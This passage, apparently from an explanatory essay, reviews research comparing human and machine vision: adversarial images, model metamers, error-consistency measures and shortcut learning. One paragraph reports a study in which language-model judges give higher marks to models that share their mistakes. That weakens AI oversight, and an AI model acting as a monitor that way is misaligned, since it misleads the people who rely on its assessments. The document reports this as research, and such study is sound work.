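- Both have the same task, and the researchers did not choose the items by testing only one side. If each side needs its own items, the study compares patterns of success and failure rather than agreement on particular items.
- Neither side has an advantage in memory or training that could explain the result.
- The human score comes from real people, and the study reports how much they differ from one another.
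- The test varies the features that might matter separately, so that it could reveal when people and the machine give the same answer for different reasons.

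## Do people fall for the images that fool machines?

A machine's labelling a picture of an armchair "ostrich" is evidence of a difference in kind only if people don't make the same mistake. Researchers mostly assumed that they don't, until Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues pointed out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) that nobody had tested this thoroughly. Since then, researchers have shown people such pictures, sometimes for a fraction of a second and sometimes for as long as they liked, and in some studies have asked them to guess what a machine would call each one.

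### Why small changes can fool a classifier

Some small change will turn nearly any picture into an adversarial example for an ordinary image classifier. *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) lists several proposed explanations. One is that networks behave almost linearly, meaning roughly that they add up many small contributions.

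A much simplified classifier shows why this matters. Suppose it multiplies each number in a picture by a weight, adds the results, and answers "armchair" if the total is above zero and "ostrich" if it is below. A typical input picture has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. Let every weight be either 0.01 or −0.01, and let the total for one armchair be 5. If each number moves by 0.004, about the smallest step a screen can show, and always in the direction that lowers the total, the total falls by

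150,528 × 0.01 × 0.004 ≈ 6

and the answer becomes "ostrich". If each number moves by the same amount in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel, and the total typically shifts by less than 0.02. This would explain why Szegedy and colleagues' digit classifier coped much better with random noise than with adversarial changes.

Other explanations concern the shape of the boundary between a network's categories, and the fact that classifiers learn to tell categories apart without learning what pictures in each category generally look like. If any of these fully explains adversarial examples, they come from the mathematics of classifiers and reveal little about what a network has learned about armchairs.

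In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the changes exploit real patterns in the data. Their evidence includes the experiment that Buckner discusses, in which a network trained on altered pictures with wrong labels learned to classify ordinary ones. Researchers call the features that made this possible non-robust features. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, describe them as predictive of a category but highly sensitive to small changes in the picture.

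If Ilyas and colleagues are right, these features are regularities in photographs that people don't use, although Buckner suspects that some are by-products of how networks process pictures. A classifier that relies on them can agree with people about ordinary photographs, because there the features people use and the ones they ignore occur together. The classifier and people can disagree when someone changes only the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues' result is compatible with the arithmetic above, which explains how thousands of faint features can outweigh the visible shape of a chair, and it also explains why a network would give those features any weight.

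### Pictures shown for a moment

Elsayed and colleagues ran the experiment that Firestone describes, with a model of the retina in front of the networks. They altered pictures to fool ten networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. In the main test, the changes were as large as 32 of the 255 steps between black and white. Changes of that size are noticeable on a screen and far larger than the average change in the pictures that Szegedy and colleagues altered so that a network would classify them as ostriches.

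The 38 participants chose between two answers in each session: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. Each picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by a rapid series of random patterns. People make mistakes at this speed even on unaltered pictures, so a small influence on their answers becomes measurable. The short display also leaves little time for later stages of the brain's visual processing to send signals back to earlier ones, which these networks cannot do.

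A change might lower accuracy just by spoiling the picture. To rule this out, Elsayed and colleagues also showed people pictures with the same change added upside down. People made more mistakes when the change was the right way up. Counting each participant once for each pair of categories they saw, this was true in 61 of 91 cases. In another test, where the changes were as large as 40 steps, neither available answer was correct. For example, people saw a picture of an aeroplane altered to make networks answer "dog", and had to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the targeted answer more than half the time for all three pairs of categories. The changes therefore pushed people towards the same wrong answers as the networks.

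The effect on people was small, however. Dujmović and colleagues put the fall in human accuracy at less than 10%, whereas the same kind of alteration succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time against two networks that were not used to design it. Comparing people with these two networks is fairer than comparing them with the original ten, because the alterations were tailored to those ten. It probably still exaggerates the difference, since the two networks were closely related to some of the ten and people were not.

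When neither answer was correct, even this weak bias towards the targeted one was significant only if people answered quickly. Elsayed and colleagues also note that people with no time limit generally still saw the original object.

Slightly longer viewing may remove the effect. In *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks* (Han, Yoon and colleagues, 2019), 14 people in a brain scanner saw each of 48 pictures for 300 milliseconds. They pressed a button if a picture belonged to the same broad category, animate or inanimate, as the one before. The researchers had altered every picture so that a network labelled it "gibbon", but people were no less accurate than with unaltered pictures. However, the task would have missed many errors. Half the pictures showed human or animal faces, and anyone who mistook one of those for a gibbon would still have given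 the right answer, because gibbons are animate too.

### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people can predict a machine's strange answers. They recruited 1,800 people online and let them look at each picture for as long as they liked. Many of the pictures were nonsense patterns that a network labels confidently, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel". Others were altered digits, photographs and three-dimensional models. In seven of the eight experiments, participants knew that a machine had given surprising answers and tried to guess them. In the other, they chose the label they thought best, and the results were much the same.

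In the first experiment, participants chose between the network's label and a random one, and 98% of them picked the network's label more often than chance would predict. Zhou and Firestone called this "surprisingly universal agreement". Dujmović and colleagues objected that the figure shows how many people agreed with the network at all, not how much they agreed. When there were 48 pictures and 48 possible labels, someone guessing at random would match the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone who matched it at least twice as agreeing with it, plus half of those who matched it exactly once. By that rule, about 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing with the network.

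Dujmović and colleagues therefore calculated the average share of pictures on which people matched the network. The table shows these averages next to Zhou and Firestone's figures, which are percentages of people.

| What people saw and chose from | People counted as agreeing | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense pattern: network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Nonsense pattern: network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
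| Nonsense pattern: 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Patterns like television static: which of eight fits the label | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digit: nine other digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Altered photograph: network's label or a random one | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Altered 3D model: network's label or a random one | 83% | 60% | 50% |

Every average is above chance, so people notice something related to the network's answer. But with 48 labels available, they chose the network's label for only about five of the 48 pictures, and nobody matched it on half of them. Much of the agreement also came from a few pictures, such as a pattern labelled "chain-link fence" that looked like one. For 21 of the 48 patterns, people did no better than chance.

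Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were eliminating implausible labels. A network labelled one pattern, which contains a fluorescent orange curve, "volcano", and that label is easy to guess if nothing else on the list has an orange curve. The researchers therefore offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the alternatives, and chose similarly tempting alternatives for nine other patterns. A hundred people saw the tempting alternatives and another hundred saw random ones. People agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random, but only 28.5% of the time when they were tempting. Guessing would give 25%.

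The exact size of this drop depends on which labels the researchers judged tempting. But the network also had those labels to choose from, among a thousand in all, and it still chose "volcano" with more than 99% confidence. The orange curve helped people rule out some labels, but something in the picture led the network to a single answer.

Zhou and Firestone conjectured that people tend to see the resemblance when the adversarial change is visible, the picture reliably fools different networks, and those networks recognise ordinary pictures as well as people do. Dujmović and colleagues came close to testing this with 20 patterns to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. When the alternative labels were tempting, people picked the networks' label slightly less often than chance would predict, though they agreed more with each other. This counts against the conjecture, but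 not decisively, since some of the ten networks, such as AlexNet from 2012, are much less accurate than people.

Zhou and Firestone also defend the networks' answers, arguing that a classifier has to pick some label and that a golden blob does look more like a bagel than a baseball. But people can see that resemblance without taking the blob for a bagel, so those who guessed "bagel" had not made the network's mistake. In the experiment with altered digits, for example, participants could see which digit each picture showed, so the researchers told them to guess which *other* digit the machine had labeled it as. Participants could sometimes find a resemblance to the wrong answer when they looked for one, but it didn't fool them.

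When people see no resemblance, the limits of their eyesight may be the reason, as Firestone argues for changes too faint for a screen to display. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight can't be the main explanation. The same method produced some patterns whose labels people could guess and others whose labels they couldn't, and nothing suggests that only the second group relied on invisible details. Networks also make mistakes when the colours in a picture or the pose of an object change, although people can see these changes and disregard them when naming the object.

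### Pictures that mislead people who have time to look

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that subtle changes to images influenced people's judgements even when they had unlimited time. In their example of a machine's error, a network labels an elephant "clock" after such a change. The influence on people can be much weaker. Someone might find the altered elephant very slightly more like a clock than the original, yet have no doubt that it is an elephant.

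Some changes do make people name the wrong object, but they come from attacks on an unusual kind of network, one trained to be harder to fool. In this adversarial training, the network is also trained on altered pictures with their correct labels. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, did this on a very large scale with CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories such as horse, frog and truck. When they attacked their best network by changing each color value by up to 8 of 255 steps, it still classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test pictures correctly. Several of the networks that Elsayed and colleagues attacked directly, with larger changes, got none right.

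The attack succeeded on the other 2,629 pictures. Three members of the research team classified these pictures without knowing the answers. Their accuracy averaged about 64%, which was about 25% lower than on the unaltered versions. The researchers judged that 727 of the altered pictures no longer clearly showed the object named by their label. Some were just unclear, but in 39% of the 727, or about 280 pictures, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network.

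It is debatable whether these answers are wrong. Elsayed and colleagues point out that an altered picture is no longer a photograph of any real scene, so it can be hard to say what it shows. They assumed that their changes were too small to alter the right answer. But if a change makes people see a dog in a picture of a horse, a network that answers "dog" is arguably applying the human concept correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues take a similar view and propose removing such pictures from the test. Without them, their network's score rises to 79.49%.

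Three judges from the research team are too few to show how often people in general would be misled, and tiny pictures are easier to turn into something else than detailed ones. But Bartoldson and colleagues also describe work by Gaziv and colleagues (2023) on detailed photographs, where attacks misled people more easily if the network under attack had been adversarially trained. This fits the idea of non-robust features, which small changes can reverse. If training stops a network from relying on them, an attacker has to alter features that people use too. Adversarially trained networks are therefore closer to people in what causes their errors, as well as in how rarely they make them.

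The study also tested GPT-4, a model that handles both pictures and text. It got 44% of the 2,629 altered pictures right, well below the human average, even though the researchers had designed the changes to fool a different network. They did not report its accuracy on the unaltered versions, so it may have made some of its errors because the pictures were tiny and hard to recognize, not because they were altered. GPT-4 is also several generations behind current models, so its score is a poor guide to theirs.

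### Model metamers

With adversarial examples, people see two pictures as the same but a network responds to them differently. Two pictures can also look completely different to people while a network responds to them in almost the same way. Researchers call these model metamers. The name comes from the study of colour, where metamers are physically different mixtures of light that look identical to people. Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025) recount in *MAME* that colour metamers helped to show that human colour vision depends on three types of sensor.

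Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, used metamers to compare networks with people. A network processes a picture in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers for the next. To make a metamer of a photograph, the researchers record the list *a* that it produces at one layer. They then start from noise and adjust it until its own list, *a*′, is nearly the same. They measure the remaining mismatch as

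‖*a*′ − *a*‖ / ‖*a*‖

where ‖*a*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in *a*. If *a* is (3, 4) and *a*′ is (3, 4.1), the mismatch is 0.1/5, or 0.02. In a network where information flows only forwards, later layers receive nothing but the output of earlier ones. A picture that matches a photograph of a dog at one layer will therefore match it from there on and will normally get the same label.

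*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) summarises an experiment in which Feather and colleagues made metamers from more than a dozen image networks and asked people to sort them into 16 categories. People could recognise some of the metamers made from early layers. Those made from deep layers looked like noise, and people sorted them with an accuracy close to chance (about 6%). The same thing happened with two networks that recognise spoken words.

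This difference is more serious than a single wrong label, because we would expect to find whatever a network has in place of a concept of a dog in its deep layers. If those layers respond the same way to a dog and to apparent static, the network's category extends far beyond the human one, at least for images that nobody would photograph.

But metamers suggest that networks differ from one another as well as from people, rather than sharing a single machine concept. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, note that in earlier results, when people couldn't recognise a network's metamers, other networks usually couldn't either. Adversarial examples often fool several networks, which suggests that networks share some features that people ignore, but metamers suggest that each network also has oddities of its own.

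Feather and colleagues tried several ways to make metamers more recognisable, including different kinds of training and filtering out fine detail. According to Xu and colleagues, adversarial training helped most, but no method made the networks fully match people.

Lukas and colleagues left the networks unchanged and made each metamer match a photograph in several networks at once. They reasoned that such a picture couldn't depend on the oddities of any one network. This worked for groups of convolutional networks, the older standard design for vision. Other networks recognised about 42% of the metamers from late layers, compared with less than 20% in most of the researchers' earlier attempts. The method failed for groups of ordinary vision transformers, a newer design. Adversarially trained transformers gave natural-looking pictures, but other networks often misclassified them. The researchers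 tested recognition with about 25 other networks instead of people. Feather and colleagues' results make this a reasonable substitute, but the study doesn't show how many of the pictures people would recognise.

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, give a reason to doubt that adversarial training reaches a network's more abstract features. They looked for pictures that kept a network's output for a category, such as "cup", fairly high while differing as much as possible from a reference picture. They measured the difference in the pixels, in a middle layer or in a deep layer. Maximizing the difference in the pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast, maximizing it in the middle layer changed texture, and maximizing it in the deep layer changed the object's pose.

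Twenty-five people then chose among 12 categories for each picture. Pictures from the adversarially trained network were easier to recognise overall, but they became harder to recognise when the researchers changed the activity of a deeper layer. Pictures from the ordinary network became easier, so the adversarially trained network lost much of its advantage. Tausani and colleagues conclude that adversarial training doesn't make these high-level features more intelligible to people, even though it works well for pixels. This doesn't contradict Feather and colleagues, who found that metamers from the deep layers of ordinary networks look like noise. They kept the chosen layer's activity the same, whereas Tausani and colleagues changed it as much as they could. Tausani and colleagues also used a picture generator that had learned from naturalistic images, which made pure noise unlikely.

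These studies start from a network and test whether people agree with it. Kamao and colleagues instead tried to find out directly which pictures people can't tell apart. They gradually altered a picture along directions taken from an adversarially trained network, and used people's answers to find the point at which they noticed the change. People were less sensitive to changes in features from the network's early layers than from its deep ones. The researchers infer that people and the network match worse in early processing, which seems at odds with the recognition experiments. However, their task was to notice any difference. Recognition is a more relevant test for comparing concepts, because someone can notice that a picture of a dog has changed and still see a dog.

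### How much of the failure people share

On this evidence, changes designed to fool ordinary networks slightly sway people who have only a fraction of a second to look, and can influence their judgements even when they have more time. But people who can take their time still recognise the object, while a network may be confidently wrong. Images made to fool networks that have had adversarial training fool people more, but those images have usually been visibly changed.

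The comparison is uneven because researchers find adversarial examples by using detailed knowledge of how a network works, and nobody has comparable knowledge of a brain. All these experiments tested people on changes designed for machines. They show that people resist the adversarial examples of ordinary networks, but Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that people might be just as vulnerable to other changes that nobody knows how to find.

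Even so, it supports the claim that machine errors differ from human ones in structure. Under every condition researchers have tried, a small change to a clear picture of an armchair can make an ordinary network call it an ostrich, but no comparable change has done this to a person with time to look. Any adversarial examples that people may have are evidently different from the ones that fool networks.

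The slight influence on people may not come from the features that fool networks. Elsayed and colleagues used changes large enough to see, and noticed that many of them disrupted edges or altered textures, which people use anyway to recognize objects. People may therefore have responded to the visible part of a change while the networks responded to all of it. If so, even this slight influence overstates how much people and networks have in common.

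None of this shows that networks have concepts that people can't grasp. Dujmović and colleagues mention networks that learned to sort pictures by a single telltale pixel alone. People wouldn't sort pictures that way, but they can understand the rule at once. Most non-robust features are surely harder to describe, and we don't know whether people could learn to use them. In Zhou and Firestone's experiment with patterns like television static, people's guesses improved over the eight trials. They might have been learning, but the same eight patterns stayed on the screen throughout, so they may just have ruled out the ones they had already used.

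## Do machines and people make mistakes on the same items?

Adversarial examples are a one-sided test, because researchers design them to make machines fail. Blurred photographs, sketches and silhouettes are a fairer test, because they are hard for both machines and people and nobody has adjusted them to fool either. If a machine sorts pictures as people do, it should tend to misclassify the same ones. Accuracy alone can't show this, since a machine and a person can be equally accurate but make their mistakes on entirely different pictures.

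### Measuring shared errors

Two accurate judges will both be right about most items, whatever methods they use. Error consistency corrects for this by applying Cohen's kappa to whether each judge's answer is right, rather than to the answers themselves. The score is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance.

Observed agreement is now the share of items on which both judges are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is what this share would be if their errors were unrelated. For judges with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, it is:

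expected agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

Suppose two judges each get 90% of 1,000 items right, so each makes 100 errors. If their errors are unrelated, they will share about 10 of them. The table shows how the score rises as they share more errors.

| Errors they share | Items both get right | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 810 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |
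| 16 | 816 | 0.832 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| 40 | 840 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 900 | 1 | 0.82 | 1 |

The scores of 0.07 and 0.33 are close to those in the first experiment to use the measure. The counts of shared errors are only illustrative, because the judges in that experiment had quite different accuracies.

The experiment comes from *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020), which proposed error consistency as a way to find out whether people and machines use the same strategy. The paper describes shared errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. Two programs can sort a list by different methods and always produce the same result. Likewise, a person and a network may both fail on a picture because it is too dark for anyone to make out.

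Two judges who use the same strategy should find the same items hard, so unrelated errors suggest different strategies. This inference isn't certain, because people guess when they can't recognise something. Two people with the same strategy could guess differently on the hardest pictures, which would lower the measured agreement between their errors.

### People and image classifiers

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared ten people with 16 standard image classifiers and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system. All the networks had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. The pictures included line drawings, silhouettes and cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one category with the texture of another. The researchers counted an answer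 to a cue-conflict image as right if it named the shape.

On the 1,280 cue-conflict images, the average error consistency between two people was 0.331. Between people and models, it was 0.068 for ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, 0.066 for CORnet-S, and 0.080 for the much older AlexNet. But CORnet-S and ResNet-50 scored 0.711 with each other. Every pair of people had more consistent errors than any person had with CORnet-S.

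Consistency was also higher between networks than between people on line drawings and silhouettes. The highest score for any pair was 0.793, between a 121-layer network and an 18-layer network on line drawings. Classifiers that were better at recognising ordinary photographs made more human-like errors on silhouettes, but not on line drawings or cue-conflict images.

The researchers concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies. But the low error consistency on cue-conflict images may also be due to a large difference in accuracy, which limits how high error consistency can be. People named the shape in 62% to 86% of those images, and ResNet-50 in only 18%.

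### Allowing for differences in accuracy

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) models a judge who copies another judge's results on some items and answers the rest independently. If the two are equally accurate, their error consistency equals the probability of copying. For example, if two judges each make 100 errors in 1,000 items and one copies a third of the other's results, they will share about 33 errors through copying and about 7 more by coincidence. Those 40 shared errors give an error consistency of 0.33.

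When two judges differ in accuracy, their highest possible score is below 1. If one gets 90% of 1,000 items right and the other gets 60%, they make 100 and 400 errors, so they can share at most 100. If they share all 100, observed agreement is 0.70 and expected agreement is 0.58, which gives the maximum score of 0.29. If one judge gets every item right, the score is zero however the other performs.

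The same calculation changes how to interpret the 2020 results. The average person was right on about 78% of the cue-conflict images, so the score between that person and ResNet-50 could not exceed about 0.12. Their actual score of 0.068 was more than half the maximum. Two people could score much higher with each other, since even a pair with accuracies of 62% and 86% could reach 0.42. CORnet-S was right as often as ResNet-50, so no difference in accuracy limited their score of 0.711.

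For judges with different accuracies, Klein and colleagues derive a general formula. Applied to right and wrong answers, it becomes:

error consistency = *c* × 2*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here *c* is the probability of copying and *p*₁ is the accuracy of the judge being copied. With the average accuracies from the cue-conflict experiment, ResNet-50 behaves as if it copied roughly 13% of a person's results, and one person behaves as if they copied roughly 33% of another's. The figure for two people is about two and a half times the figure for ResNet-50 and a person, whereas the raw scores of 0.331 and 0.068 differ by a factor of nearly five.

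ResNet-50's low accuracy shows that, unlike people, it seldom classifies pictures by shape when texture points to a different answer. A low error consistency score can reflect this difference, but it can also arise because the network's errors don't fall on the pictures that people find hard.

### The size of the gap

For *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) collected a much larger set of human answers, 85,120 from 90 people in a laboratory. They used 17 sets of altered pictures and ran 52 models on the same pictures. The best models were at least as accurate as people on most of the sets, but they made different errors from people, while most models made errors similar to one another's.

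To see how much of these results chance could explain, Klein and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples from the data, allowing pictures to repeat within a sample, and recalculated every score. People remained more consistent with one another than models were with people. The order of the models was less certain, because each model's range of plausible scores overlapped with its neighbours'. The researchers found the same problem in Brain-Score, the public ranking of networks, where any of the top ten models might have been the second most consistent with people.

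Individual scores are noisy because each depends on a small number of errors. With 400 pictures, the range of plausible scores for one pair of judges is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in the 2021 study. That gap is still reliable because it is an average over many people and many sets of pictures, but a difference between two models on a single set may be due to chance.

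This analysis rules out chance as the cause of the gap, but it doesn't remove the effect of accuracy. Two people are usually closer in accuracy than a person and a model, which gives pairs of people an advantage. Klein and colleagues did not recalculate the gap using only conditions in which people and models were similarly accurate. That would have meant judging each model on different pictures, so the models' scores could not have been compared.

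Future experiments could be improved by using pictures hard enough that people get half of them wrong. A model's error consistency would then equal the proportion of human results that it seems to copy, whatever its own accuracy. Nobody has yet measured the gap between models and people this way, so we know it exists but not how large it would be if they were equally accurate.

### Pictures of different difficulty

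An average over all the altered pictures also hides how much people agree with each other as pictures become harder. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed 14 of the 17 sets from the 2021 study. They treated each strength of each alteration as a separate condition and ordered the resulting 65 conditions by how hard people found them. Researchers had usually ordered such pictures by physical settings, such as the amount of blur or noise, but there is no obvious way to compare an amount of blur with an amount of noise.

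Each condition's difficulty score compares people's accuracy on the altered pictures with their accuracy on unaltered ones:

difficulty score = (mean for altered pictures − mean for unaltered pictures) / standard deviation for unaltered pictures

The means and the standard deviation are in log odds of a correct answer, because percentages bunch together near 100%. Suppose people answer correctly for 90% of unaltered pictures, a log odds of 2.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If they answer correctly for 60% of the altered pictures, a log odds of 0.4, the score is (0.4 − 2.2)/0.3, or −6.

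A statistical clustering method divided the conditions into four groups. In the easiest group, people did about as well as on unaltered pictures. The next two groups were moderately and severely difficult. In the last, people did no better than chance and hardly agreed with one another. Xu and colleagues left that group out when they ranked the models, because people's errors had too little in common for a model to be expected to match them.

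The study tested 31 models of three kinds: convolutional networks, vision transformers, and vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn from pictures and text together. People were more consistent with one another than almost any model was with them. Vision-language models came closest overall. Convolutional networks resembled people more than vision transformers did on moderately difficult pictures, but less on severely difficult ones. With heavy blur or noise, the error consistency between convolutional networks and people fell almost to zero.

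The comparison can't show that learning from language makes a model's errors more human, because the vision-language models had also learned from far more pictures than most of the others. Ordering pictures by human difficulty also doesn't equalise the accuracies of people and models, so some models may have scored low partly because they were more accurate than people. The human baseline comes from only four people in each condition.

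### Choosing the same wrong label

Error consistency ignores which wrong answer was given. If a person takes a blurred dog for a bear and a network takes it for a bicycle, the measure counts this as agreement, because both are wrong. For comparing concepts, which wrong label was chosen is at least as interesting as the error itself, because someone who mistakes a dog for a bear has noticed something that dogs and bears have in common.

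Xu and colleagues therefore used a second measure, misclassification agreement, which is Cohen's kappa calculated on the labels two judges chose for the pictures they both got wrong. On moderately difficult pictures, several models agreed with people almost as much as people agreed with one another. The researchers suggest that some alterations create "false leads", which hide the true category and make the picture look like a particular other one. Some of these evidently mislead both people and machines.

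This is the best evidence in these experiments that machines can make humanlike errors. It is limited because people agreed only modestly with one another on this measure, which makes their level of agreement easier for models to reach. The similarity also depended on how the pictures were altered. When pictures were severely blurred, people still tended to choose the same wrong labels as one another, but models matched them much less well. When contrast was very low, people agreed closely about which pictures they could recognise but hardly at all about the wrong labels, as expected if they were guessing.

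The same model can therefore seem human-like by one measure but not by the other. A network may fail on pictures that people recognise easily, which lowers its error consistency, but still make human-like mistakes on the pictures that both get wrong. Such a network differs from people in what makes a picture hard, but its categories may resemble one another much as human categories do.

### Models with more human errors

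Geirhos and colleagues found in 2021 that models trained on larger collections of pictures often made more human-like errors. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) narrowed the gap between machine and human errors further by classifying pictures with programs that generate pictures from written descriptions.

With the program Imagen, for example, the method adds random noise to a picture and has the program restore it once for each category, using a label such as "a bad photo of a dog". The program's answer is the label whose restored picture is closest to the original. Nobody trained the program to classify anything, but to restore a picture of a dog it must have learned a good deal about what dogs look like, whereas an ordinary classifier needs only features that separate dogs from the other categories.

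The table shows average results on the 17 sets of pictures from the 2021 study. Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti are the picture generators, and the others are more familiar kinds of model.

| Model | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| CLIP | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer | 0.80 | 0.26 |
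| Parti | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Noisy Student | 0.83 | 0.17 |

ResNet-50 scores higher here than the 0.068 it reached on cue-conflict images because most of the other sets are easier for it. The most accurate model in the table, Noisy Student, makes the least human-like errors. Imagen's errors were the most human-like of any model the researchers tested, but they were still much less consistent with people's errors than people's errors are with each other.

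On average, Imagen and CLIP were equally close to people in accuracy, so a better match in accuracy doesn't explain Imagen's lead over CLIP. But that lead is only 0.03, and differences between neighbouring models in this test are often too small to distinguish from chance. Imagen's larger lead over ResNet-50 is harder to interpret because Imagen is also much closer to people in accuracy. The generators and classifiers also differed in size and training data, so the results don't show that learning to generate pictures made the errors more like people's.

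Familiarity with the pictures may also have helped. Geirhos and colleagues chose the 17 sets to be unlike ImageNet, but models such as Imagen and CLIP learned from far larger and more varied collections, which may well contain sketches and stylised pictures. *LAION-C* (2025) introduces a set of distorted pictures meant to be unfamiliar even to models trained on pictures from across the web. Its distance from one such training collection is about 70 on a standard measure, compared with about 40 for an older set of distorted photographs. *LAION-C* also uses error consistency to compare people with models. Human-like errors on its pictures would be stronger evidence of a similar strategy, because a model could rely less on having seen similar distortions before.

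The generators' results and the two reanalyses all show that people's errors resemble one another more than they resemble machines'. But all three use the human answers from the 2021 study, so they are not independent measurements of how alike people are. The people who gave those answers saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, because the researchers, like Elsayed and colleagues, wanted to limit feedback within the brain. People with more time would make fewer errors, and perhaps different ones.

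### Why machines resemble one another

ResNet-50 and CORnet-S were more than twice as consistent with each other as two people were, but networks don't all seem to share a way of seeing that is foreign to people. When Jaini and colleagues grouped models and people by their errors on cue-conflict images, the ordinary classifiers formed one group, while the picture generators fell into the same group as the people.

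Similar training is a more likely explanation. The classifiers in the 2020 experiment had all learned to sort the same photographs into the same categories. Labels can't be the whole reason, because the 2021 study included networks trained on photographs without labels, and they made much the same errors as the others. The photographs themselves may matter more. If so, the similarity between networks is partly a result of what researchers happened to train them on, and is weak evidence of what machines must be like.

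Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) report in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that language models are also becoming more alike in their mistakes. They adapted error consistency to multiple-choice questions by counting two different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probability that each model gives to every option. On a question with two options, a model that gives the first option 51% and a model that gives it 49% choose different answers, but their predictions are almost identical.

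For each question, observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. For questions with *m* options, expected agreement is:

expected agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)/(*m* − 1)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right option. The second term is smaller than in ordinary error consistency because two models that are both wrong only sometimes choose the same wrong option. If there are four options and both models give the right one an average probability of 60%, expected agreement is 0.36 + 0.16/3, or about 0.41. The rest of the calculation is the same as before.

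Goel and colleagues applied this measure to 130 language models on two large sets of questions. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The measure adjusts for accuracy, so this isn't just because good models are usually right. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar mistakes, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend either. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

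This fits the claim by Huh and colleagues that models converge as they improve, but it doesn't show what they are converging on. No people answered the questions, so the models could be coming to share human mistakes, or mistakes that no person would make. Some shared mistakes could even be right answers marked wrong because of errors in the answer key. The result also doesn't show whether language models resemble one another more than people do. The evidence on that still comes mainly from image classifiers and from Li and colleagues' video experiment.

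Shared mistakes cause problems when one machine marks another's work. In a further experiment, Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of answers from a smaller model in its own family and 67% from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). A language model is therefore a risky judge of whether another one has understood a concept as people do, because it may accept a mistake it would make itself.

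## Do machines recognise objects by different features?

Even when a person and a network make errors on the same items, they may be using different features. Both may label a photograph "cow", although the person goes by the animal's outline and the network by the grass around it. These two features nearly always occur together in ordinary photographs, so researchers have to separate them. They can make the features indicate different answers, or remove one and check whether the person and the network still answer correctly.

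### A network that recognised hospitals

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) reviews many apparently unrelated failures of neural networks and argues that they all occurred because the networks had learned shortcuts. One network recognised cows on grassland but not on a beach. Another seemed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, but did so partly by recognising which hospital an image came from.

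For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled "pneumonia", compared with about 1% of the NIH ones. The researchers scored the network by the probability that it would rate a random X-ray with pneumonia as more likely to show the disease than a random one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

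A rule that ignores the lungs can do well on this score by rating every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. About 92% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of those without it. If ties count as half, the expected score is:

0.92 × 0.80 + ½ × (0.92 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.80) ≈ 0.86

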